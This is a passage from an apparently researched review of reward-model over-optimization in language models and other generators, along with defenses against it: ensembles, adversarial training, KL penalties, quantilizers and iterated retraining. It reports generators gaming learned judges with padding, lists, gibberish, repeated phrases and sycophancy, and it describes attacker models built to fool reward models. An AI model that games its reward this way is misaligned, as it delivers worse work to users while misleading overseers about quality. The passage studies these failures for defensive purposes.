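The cautious method prevented a loss with the weakest judge but made little difference with the best ones. The comparison favours this method because the researchers chose the best β for it but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the theory behind Huang and colleagues' method underestimates best-of-n. Because people usually train and evaluate reward models on pairs of answers, the paper measures success by how often the chosen answer beats a random one, and the judge's error by how often it ranks a pair wrongly. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and Huang and colleagues' method can do much worse than the paper's own variant of best-of-n. Ordinary best-of-n still gets worse if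 n is too large. The variant avoids this by penalizing an output only when selection makes it more than a set number of times as likely as it was before.

Khalaf and colleagues instead tune the strength of selection using examples with known quality. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, converts the judge's scores into quantiles and finds the n at which estimated quality stops rising. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks a response with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the judge's score. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one experiment with 60,000 responses, they made the judge's scores match true quality except in the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 samples or more, tuned soft selection achieved roughly 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a larger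 one's preferences, and the best setting was λ = 0 for those that were misleading throughout.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that quality has at most one turning point as n changes. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, if the average quality at quantile u is Q(u) = u − u^10 + u^100, best-of-n quality rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at about n = 26, and then climbs towards 1. Gui and colleagues prove only that best-of-n quality has no more turning points than Q(u). Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only if Q(u) has a single peak.

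Labelled examples aren't always available, so some methods use only the judge's scores. Yano and colleagues fit two normal curves to the scores for each problem and assume that the curve with the higher mean represents correct answers. After at least 32 samples, the program stops if the other curve is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. With one reward model that was often exploited, this improved accuracy on problems where best-of-n eventually did harm, but not on problems where accuracy kept rising. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail from each prompt's highest scores and uses it to decide how cautiously to select.

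You can't tell from the distribution of scores alone whether the highest-scoring answers are good or bad. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help, although they didn't test *Best-of-Tails* itself. Labelled answers predicted this well. In the six failing programming cases, using them to choose a limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A soft selection rule based on ranks did equally well.

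## Do ensembles and adversarially trained reward models help?

Both help, but neither makes a judge safe to optimize against without limit. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, which can stop a generator from exploiting a flaw that only one of them has, but not one they all share. Adversarial training teaches a reward model to give low scores to outputs that used to fool it, so it protects mainly against the kinds of output the training covered.

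### Combining several scores

Suppose each of k judges reports an output's true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the judges' errors are unrelated, averaging five judges reduces the variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 60%, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. Adding judges therefore helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share.

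Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

- mean: (R₁ + … + R_k)/k
- minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- penalized mean: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty

Here is how the rules treat a good answer and a bad one when there are five judges and λ is 0.5:

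| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, one judge fooled | 9.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −3.58 |
| Bad, all judges fooled | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

If one judge overrates the bad answer by enough, the mean ranks it above the good answer, but the other two rules don't. If all five judges overrate it, every rule ranks it first, and the penalty for disagreement is only 0.01 because their scores barely differ.

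Taking the minimum means that a single overly harsh judge can give a good answer a low score. It also requires the judges to use the same scale, which training on comparisons doesn't ensure, because only the differences between scores count. If one judge's scores for some prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the other four judges have no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each compared pair to add up to zero.

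### Five reward models against one

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same 46,000 comparisons and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped.

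The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. There was no over-optimization when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking their minimum or penalized mean, but there was with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

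Such percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The win rates look more modest. In the same noisy runs, the gold model preferred the ensembles' choices to a single reward model's on about 58% of prompts. For the other two sizes, also with noisy labels, the ensembles won this percentage of comparisons with single reward models:

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, penalized mean | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, penalized mean |
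|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

An ensemble can therefore still add something when its members are nearly as large as the generator.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalized mean only reduced over-optimization. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which held back the generator's improvement considerably. With the small KL penalty, the ensembles' results stayed stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, and the benefits persisted when 35% of the labels were flipped.

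Four reward models worked about as well as five and noticeably better than three. Most reasonable values of λ gave similar results. During training on noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalized mean. This fits the idea that the mean lets a generator exploit whichever member overrates an output.

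The reward models' losses on held-out comparisons didn't predict which of them a generator would exploit. In one group of five, the reward model with the highest loss wasn't over-optimized in best-of-n, while others with lower losses were. So an engineer couldn't have used the losses to pick the best member and drop the rest.

The paper's sample answers show a limit of these results. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a generator trained on a single reward model repeated many times that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The generator trained on the penalized mean repeated itself less, but it put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The ensemble apparently removed much of the reward for padding, but it can't catch a factual error that none of its five small reward models can detect.

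### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with judges trained on human annotations. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which also determined what part of the training text each one saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare "pretrain ensembles", whose five members each come from a different copy, with "finetune ensembles", whose five members all come from the same copy.

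All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data. But when two reward models from different copies each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same copy shared more errors, so when one picked an output it had overrated, the others tended to overrate that output too.

Pretrain ensembles did better than finetune ensembles or single reward models. The researchers selected summaries of Reddit posts with best-of-n and compared them with unselected summaries, using a larger reward model to decide which was better. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with pretrain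 ensembles.

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the judges it was used to check, and it missed some of the over-optimization. The researchers found more when they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons.

Even pretrain ensembles failed when all their members rewarded the same habit. About 8% of the answers to requests for help in the human comparisons were lists, but after training against the ensemble, the generator wrote lists about half the time. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward measured whether news summaries were factually consistent with the article, the generator wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which makes mistakes less likely but the summary less useful. Generators trained against individual members mostly developed the same habits.

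Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the raters don't seem to have favoured lists, and the error probably arose in the reward models. The cause is less clear for length. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the reward models may have learned a real but weak preference and extended it far beyond the lengths that the raters saw.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well in borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can push the generator into regions where every member of the ensemble errs in the same direction. The members' scores then agree, so a penalty on disagreement has no effect.

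### How far the two studies agree

Both studies find that ensembles beat single reward models and that reinforcement learning can still over-optimize against an ensemble. They differ on whether an ensemble with a mild KL penalty is enough to prevent this, and on which rule to use for combining the reward models' scores. The plain mean did worst in Coste and colleagues' noisy runs, while Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, with the mean usually at or near the top.

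The labels are a likely explanation for Coste and colleagues' better results. More varied judges can't be the reason, because all their ensembles were of the finetune kind. Randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour long answers, lists or anything else, but human raters can share a bias, and every reward model trained on their labels will learn it. The cautious rules work well against scattered errors but can't correct shared ones. The gold model may also have missed some faults.

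Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee enough variety either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems from the average verdict of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Its accuracy improved, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. That experiment used the mean, the least cautious rule, and one of the four judges was the generator itself. But the invented-policy refusals that Liu, Yu and colleagues found fooled three judges at once, so even the lowest of their scores would have been high.

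### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory and computation of one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the weights of several reward models into a single network. They fine-tune the models from the same pretrained model, with different settings and data orders. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would produce nonsense, but networks with the same pretraining stay similar enough for the average to work.

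A simplified model in the paper shows why averaging the weights might be better than averaging the scores. Suppose each training run has probability p of learning to use a certain feature. With many runs, the feature's influence is proportional to p if we average the scores, but to p² if we average the weights. With averaged weights, a feature that has a 90% chance of being learned therefore has 0.81 times the influence of one that every run learns, and a feature with a 10% chance has only 0.01 times. This suppresses the quirks of individual runs more strongly than averaging the scores does. In an experiment with 25% of the labels flipped, the averaged network memorized fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

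The researchers then used the averaged networks to train generators. The generator trained with an average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The language model that made these comparisons had also supplied the labels for training the reward models. Quality still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse but didn't raise peak quality.

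A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps all its influence, so Ramé and colleagues expect that if every reward model relies on length, the average will too. A single network also provides no measure of disagreement, so the penalized mean can't be used. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a compromise that needs fewer resources than a full ensemble, in which the members share most of their weights but each has a small set of its own. It reports that these ensembles resist exploitation better when the separate weights are small additions throughout the network (an approach called LoRA) than when they are only in the final layer.

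### Training reward models on outputs that fool them

Since an attacker can't nudge text as it can pixels, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write the attacks. It learns by reinforcement learning to find answers that one reward model, the one under attack, likes and a second one doubts. If R₁ and R₂ are their scores, in standard deviations from the average, the attacker's reward is

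R₁ − λR₂

provided that R₁ is higher than the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. The researchers used values of λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1.5 on the first model and −2 on the second earns 21.5 points, while one that scores 1.5 on both earns −13.5. The heavy weight on R₂ matters because the attacker might otherwise find good answers that both models like to different degrees.

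The researchers attacked three leading reward models and showed people 50 pairs of answers for each. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher but people thought it was worse. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% against one with 340 billion. When the researchers instead over-optimized a generator against the same reward models, 18% to 24% of its answers met this standard.

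Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron gave them to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another. That seems encouraging for ensembles, but the attacker's reward favoured answers on which two judges disagreed, so the search would have missed any weakness they shared.

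To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues:

1. keep only attacks that score above average on the model and cause unusually strong disagreement;
2. pair each one with an ordinary answer that scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as the better one;
3. add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch;
4. attack the new model and repeat.

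The new pairs don't need human labels. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks resemble one another and the model overfits to them.

With reward models repaired in this way, generators kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with ordinary ones, according to language models that compared the answers. Training was also more stable than with ensembles that averaged their members' scores or penalized disagreement. In a separate experiment with a gold model, the repair raised peak quality only slightly, and its main benefit was that quality declined later and less. The repair didn't reduce accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where the repaired model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary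 training.

Bukharin and colleagues also checked how well disagreement between two reward models predicts low quality. Disagreement had a correlation with the gold score of −0.70 among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. So strong disagreement is a good warning sign, but penalizing every small disagreement, as the penalized mean does, may mostly add noise. The paper acknowledges that the method still misses any answer that both reward models overrate.

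*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of adversarial training. Generators trained against the resulting reward models drifted less from the original model, and a language model preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase this preference further, and it made the reward model worse at predicting ordinary comparisons than one trained without it, much as happens with image classifiers.

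*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies the idea to judges that check each step of a solution. A generator changes correct steps into wrong ones, and the judge learns to catch them. The rewards depend on whether a step is actually correct, so they don't have to rely on a second reward model's score. This is possible only when correctness can be established without a learned judge.

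*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains an "auditor" to recognize exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activations, while a "hacker" model searches for answers that exploit the reward model. A hacker trained only to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, and an auditor trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits on others. This suggests that different exploits share features in the reward model's activations, which would help a defender deal with exploits missing from the training data.

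### Rewording the answers

Engineers can also test a reward model without training an attacker. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the prompts and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. They paraphrased text, added typos, put quotation marks around both answers and renamed variables in programs. In a harsher test, they added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

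All ten leading reward models became less accurate when the benchmark was changed, and some did worse than chance under some changes. In the original mathematics problems, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. That model had apparently learned partly to recognize the box, and a generator could learn to exploit this. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original benchmark was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

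To make a reward model steadier, Wu and colleagues trained it to give an answer y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores. If s is the human rating, the loss for each answer is

(R(y) − s)² + 10·(R(y) − R(y′))²

This also helped with changes that the training didn't include:

| Type of prompt | Original accuracy, ordinary training | Original accuracy, paraphrase training | Accuracy after changes, ordinary | Accuracy after changes, paraphrase |
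|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On difficult chat prompts, the training nearly halved the drop in accuracy when the text was altered, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. On reasoning prompts, the model still lost 15.8 points. It also became less accurate on the original text in every category, and on safety prompts it was less accurate on the altered text too. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, or chose answers for training a generator, a language model preferred the steadier reward model's results in up to 59% of cases. So the training helps under moderate optimization, but a generator can still gain from any habit that survives paraphrasing, such as flattery or extra length.

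Language models used as judges have similar problems. *Judge Reliability Harness* tests whether a judge's score stays the same when an edit preserves an answer's meaning and changes when an edit alters it. In preliminary experiments with four judges on four benchmarks, none was reliable on all four benchmarks.

*HARVE* (2026) repairs known weaknesses without retraining. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers h, and its last layer computes the score w·h. The method compares good answers with ones that use a known trick, such as stylistic polish without substance, to find the directions in which the trick moves h. It then removes the part of w that points in those directions, so that moving h along them no longer affects the score. Across eight reward models, this added 21.1 percentage points to the share of pairs in which the good answer beat one using a targeted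 trick, 13.7 points more than fine-tuning added. The method needs examples of each trick, so it can't repair a weakness that nobody has found.

Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand, without targeting a particular reward model, and expected targeted attacks to do more damage. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that optimization can find meaningless text that the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2 scores higher than answers written by GPT-5.

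## Does it help to limit the optimization or keep retraining the judge?

Limiting the optimization helps if engineers can tell where to stop, and retraining the judge helps as long as they keep doing it. A limit keeps the generator near outputs that the judge scores reliably, but it also rules out some real improvement. Retraining corrects errors that the generator has already found, but it needs new labels each time, and the generator may then find new errors.

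### What a KL penalty aims for

Training with a KL penalty looks for the output distribution p that maximizes

(average of r under p) − β·KL(p, p₀)

where r is the judge's score, p₀ is the original generator's distribution and β is the strength of the penalty. The best p has an exact formula, the one that DPO starts from:

p*(x) = p₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r, as DPO does, and substituting the result turns the quantity to maximize into

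β·log Z − β·KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is zero if p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the maximum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The original generator is the prior, and e^(r/β) is the evidence from the judge. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the predicted odds that people prefer one output to another are e raised to the difference between the two scores. With β = 1, training multiplies the generator's original odds of producing one output rather than the other by those predicted odds. With β = 0.1, the predicted odds are first raised to the tenth power, as if the judge's opinion were ten independent pieces of evidence.

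Classifier guidance has the same form. At scale s, its target is p(x)·p(y | x)^s, or p(x)·e^(s·log p(y | x)). The diffusion model is the original distribution, the score is the classifier's log-probability, and β is 1/s. The sampler only approximates this target because it applies the formula to noisy images at each step. A log-probability can't exceed zero, which limits what an adversarial image can gain. If the classifier gives an adversarial image 100% and a real goldfinch 99%, a scale of 10 favours the adversarial image by a factor of only about 1.1. An ideal sampler would therefore rarely produce that image unless the diffusion model already produced it often.

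Reward model scores usually have no such ceiling. Suppose a generator has three possible outputs. The plain one scores 0, the good one scores 2, and both scores match their true quality. The third also has a true quality of 0, but the judge gives it 5.

| β | Plain | Good | Overrated | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 89.99% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
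| 2 | 76.7% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 54.4% | 44.7% | 0.9% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 63.8% | 25.7% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.002% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 4.98 | 0.01 |

As β falls, the judge's score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at a β of about 0.57 and then collapses. The overrated output starts out 1,000 times rarer than the good one but scores 3 points higher, so it becomes more common than the good one once e^(3/β) exceeds 1,000, which happens when β falls below about 0.43.

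The penalty would suppress a rare but excellent output just as strongly. If the third output deserved its score of 5, a β of 1 would still keep it below 1%. He and colleagues therefore penalized only images with suspicious scores.

In practice β is often far below 1. Coste and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 0.2 in their ensemble experiments. When β is 0.01, a lead of one point multiplies the odds by e^100. With such a weak penalty, training probably ends long before the generator reaches p*, so the number of training steps also limits the optimization.

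### Stopping early

Engineers can save copies of the generator during training and keep one from before the decline. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than this. Whatever the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence. At the same distance, penalized runs got higher scores from the judge but no better gold scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

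It is hard to know which copy of the generator to keep, because the judge's score usually keeps rising after true quality peaks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories, each against a reward model built from human preferences. On the outside benchmarks they used to estimate true quality, the counselling score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, and the writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, while both reward models' scores kept rising.

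Early stopping doesn't need such an outside check at every step. A team might have human raters check 10 saved copies, which costs far less than having people score every training output. It might also stop at the KL divergence where an earlier run peaked. Gao and colleagues found that generators of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but the peak changes with the reward model, so the team would need to check again after changing the judge.

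### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single output can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to programs that maximize a flawed goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes one such program, whose goal is to make money on the stock market and doesn't include avoiding a crash.

A quantilizer ranks everything the original generator might produce by the judge's score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from it at random in the original proportions. When q = 1, it is the same as the original generator. As q approaches zero, it becomes a search for the highest score.

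Outputs in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and all others disappear. The new probability of any output x is therefore at most p₀(x)/q. If c(x) is the harm an output does, and is never negative, then

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q)·(expected harm under the original generator)

If the original generator produces something harmful once in 10,000 outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100, even if the judge ranks every harmful output at the top. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten.

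In the three-output example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the good output 99.9% of the time and the overrated one 0.1%. With a KL penalty, even the best β gives the good output only about 68% of the time. A KL penalty can also fail when the judge's errors have heavy tails, because some scores are then extreme. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the outputs, so it picks the overrated one equally often whether it scores 5 or 5 million. But q has to be large enough, because the overrated output's share rises to 10% at q = 0.001 and to 100% at q = 0.0001.

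Best-of-n has a similar cap of n but uses it less efficiently. On average, best-of-100 picks an output at the 99.0th percentile, while a quantilizer with the same cap picks one at the 99.5th.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails if the judge can underrate outputs without limit. The original generator might then look harmless on average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and drop the benefits. The cap also has to apply to whole outputs, because quantilizing each of 100 tokens with q = 0.5 could make some answers 2^100 times as likely.

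Carey tested the idea in three simulated environments with misleading hand-written rewards. A hopping robot, for instance, earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimizer learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human plays, beat the optimizers in all three environments. But quantilizing did substantially better than imitating all the human plays only for the robot, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two environments. One of those two was a pinball game, the only environment where the guarantee applied. The top 10% of its 380 recorded games is 38, which may have been too few to learn from.

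For image and language models, the obvious choice is to sample from the original generator. A quantilizer can't do better than that generator's best samples, and it needs about 1/q samples for each output. *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from. If the generator often produced subtle falsehoods, the bound would have little value.

### Labelling what the generator produces now

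A judge learns little about outputs that are missing from its training data. In the three-output example, 10,000 comparisons between random pairs of the original generator's outputs would include the overrated output about twice. After optimization with β = 0.5, it would appear in about 45% of pairs. Raters would reject it thousands of times, and a judge retrained on their choices would learn to score it lower.

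In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs (the generators here) to play Atari games using a reward model that learned from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. The reward model normally kept receiving new comparisons during training. When it received them only at the start, the programs exploited it. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys. The labels in this test came from the real game score, so human rating errors didn't cause this.

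A judge can fail in this way even after a full course of fresh labels. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took reward models from successful runs on nine games, froze them, and trained new programs from scratch against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new programs learned to raise the predicted reward while their real scores plummeted. When labelling continued during training, real scores sometimes dropped for a while, but the researchers found no lasting exploitation.

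### Repeated rounds with language models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much repeated retraining helps language models. Each round went as follows:

1. The current generator, with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one.
2. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, learned from the comparisons.
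3. The generator trained against this reward model for 6,000 steps.

The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every design, and varied what carried over from one round to the next.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, generators that restarted from their original weights each round kept positive gold scores even at high divergences. Training the reward models on comparisons pooled from all rounds worked best, but training them on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse. Those reward models had no more data than the first round's, which is good evidence that fresh comparisons help even without increasing the amount of data.

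Some of pooling's advantage probably comes from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than guessing, so the first-round judges here may have been unusually easy to exploit. A run with 4,000 comparisons from the original generator would have shown how much of the advantage came from the extra data.

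Keeping the previous round's generator worked badly. Its outputs had become less varied, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady gains, but the most over-optimized runs still didn't recover, so stopping late can do damage that a better judge doesn't repair.

Averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds added little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, taking either the average or the minimum worked nearly as well as pooling the data. Gains slowed after three rounds, and every design still showed a little over-optimization after four. In each round, the judge's scores and the gold scores diverged again once the generator's answers had become very different from those in the comparisons.

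Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on bad habits they had already found, but a generator trained against the new version still exploited it. Their method, Dynalize, instead corrects the score during training and leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and may add one bad habit to a list. A smaller language model checks every response for the listed habits, and each match lowers the response's score by 0.5 points.

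With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". "Okay" spread under Dynalize too, until a penalty targeted it. At step 200, Dynalize scored 3.80 on the counselling benchmark and 60.5 on the writing benchmark, compared with 3.37 and 54.8 without penalties. The best saved copies from the runs without penalties had reached 3.69 and 58.9, so perfectly timed early stopping would have achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement.

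*CoRe* (2026) applies continual retraining to video by refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples. Like Gao and colleagues, it attributes over-optimization mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

### What generative adversarial networks add

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, keeps retraining its judge, called the discriminator, to tell real images from the generator's. If a faint pattern fools the discriminator, many generated images soon contain it, and the discriminator learns to reject it. No one has to label the images by hand, because the training program knows which ones are real.

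Training two networks against each other can be unstable, even in a very small example. Suppose every real image is the number 0, the generator always produces the number g, and the discriminator scores an image x as d·x. In each round, the discriminator lowers the generated image's score by changing d to d − 0.1g, and the generator raises it by changing g to g + 0.1d, using the old value of d. The solution is g = 0 and d = 0. But every round multiplies d² + g² by 1.01, so the two numbers circle the solution while moving away from it. After 500 rounds, they are about 12 times as far from it as when they started. Real GANs are more complicated, and engineers have ways to damp the cycling, but GANs are known for unstable training and for generators that end up producing only a few kinds of image.

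Iterated RLHF could cycle too. Wolf and colleagues discuss a theorem under which repeated retraining settles on a stable judge. The theorem requires small changes in the judge to cause only small changes in the generator's outputs, a condition that reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet.

Freezing the discriminator at the end removes the protection. In the toy example, if d is frozen at 0.5, a larger g always scores higher, so the generator moves away from the real images without limit. Even after ideal training the discriminator would be a poor judge. The best discriminator gives an image the probability

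p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

which is 50% everywhere once the generator matches the real images. The discriminator then has no reason to keep rejecting patterns that the generator gave up long ago, and its training doesn't determine its score for images that neither source produces. A new search can look for high scores there. Gao and colleagues list discriminators alongside reward models as fixed judges that too much optimization will exploit. The frozen Atari reward models failed in much the same way, since each had trained alongside one program and then faced another.

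A discriminator also has an easier target than a reward model, because it only has to recognize real images. A reward model can reward an answer for being better than anything in the training data, which a discriminator can't do, but it needs someone to say which new answers are better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called APO that trains the reward model and the language model against each other without new human labels at every step. The survey warns that the two models may settle on exploits that are harder to see.

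### Cost and benefit

A KL penalty requires running the original generator alongside the new one, and early stopping requires a few outside evaluations. Both need few resources compared with training, and their main drawback is lost improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making very capable AI systems optimize less strongly when they run would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. For today's generators, the runs that got worse after their peak show that optimization can be limited without losing quality, provided engineers can locate the peak.

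Retraining the judge allows more optimization, but its cost depends on who supplies the labels. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of game clips took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Comparisons by clinical psychologists would cost far more. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor for each seed and design, but their generator was small and the gold model supplied free labels. Language models can supply cheap labels for larger systems, but a generator may then learn to exploit the labelling model's errors, and more rounds with the same labeller would not correct those errors.

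## What happens when molecules and proteins are designed against a learned scorer?

The search often finds designs that score well but fail in the laboratory, though some very successful protein design uses the same method. In 2022, researchers tested 150 proteins designed to score highly with AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, and almost none were soluble. BindCraft, a design program published in 2025, also searches for high AlphaFold2 scores, yet seven of the nine proteins in its first test bound their intended partner. Laboratory results like these are better evidence about exploitation than another model's score.

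### Control scores for molecules

A drug candidate usually has to act on a particular protein in the body, and chemists train a judge to predict from a molecule's structure whether it will. Renz and colleagues tested whether generators exploit such judges in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019). They took public data on three proteins (EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2), split each dataset in half, and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score here is the share of trees that predict "active". The forests supplied three scores:

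- the optimization score, from a forest trained on one half of the data, which the generator tried to raise;
- the model control score, from a forest trained on the same half with a different random seed;
- the data control score, from a forest trained on the other half.

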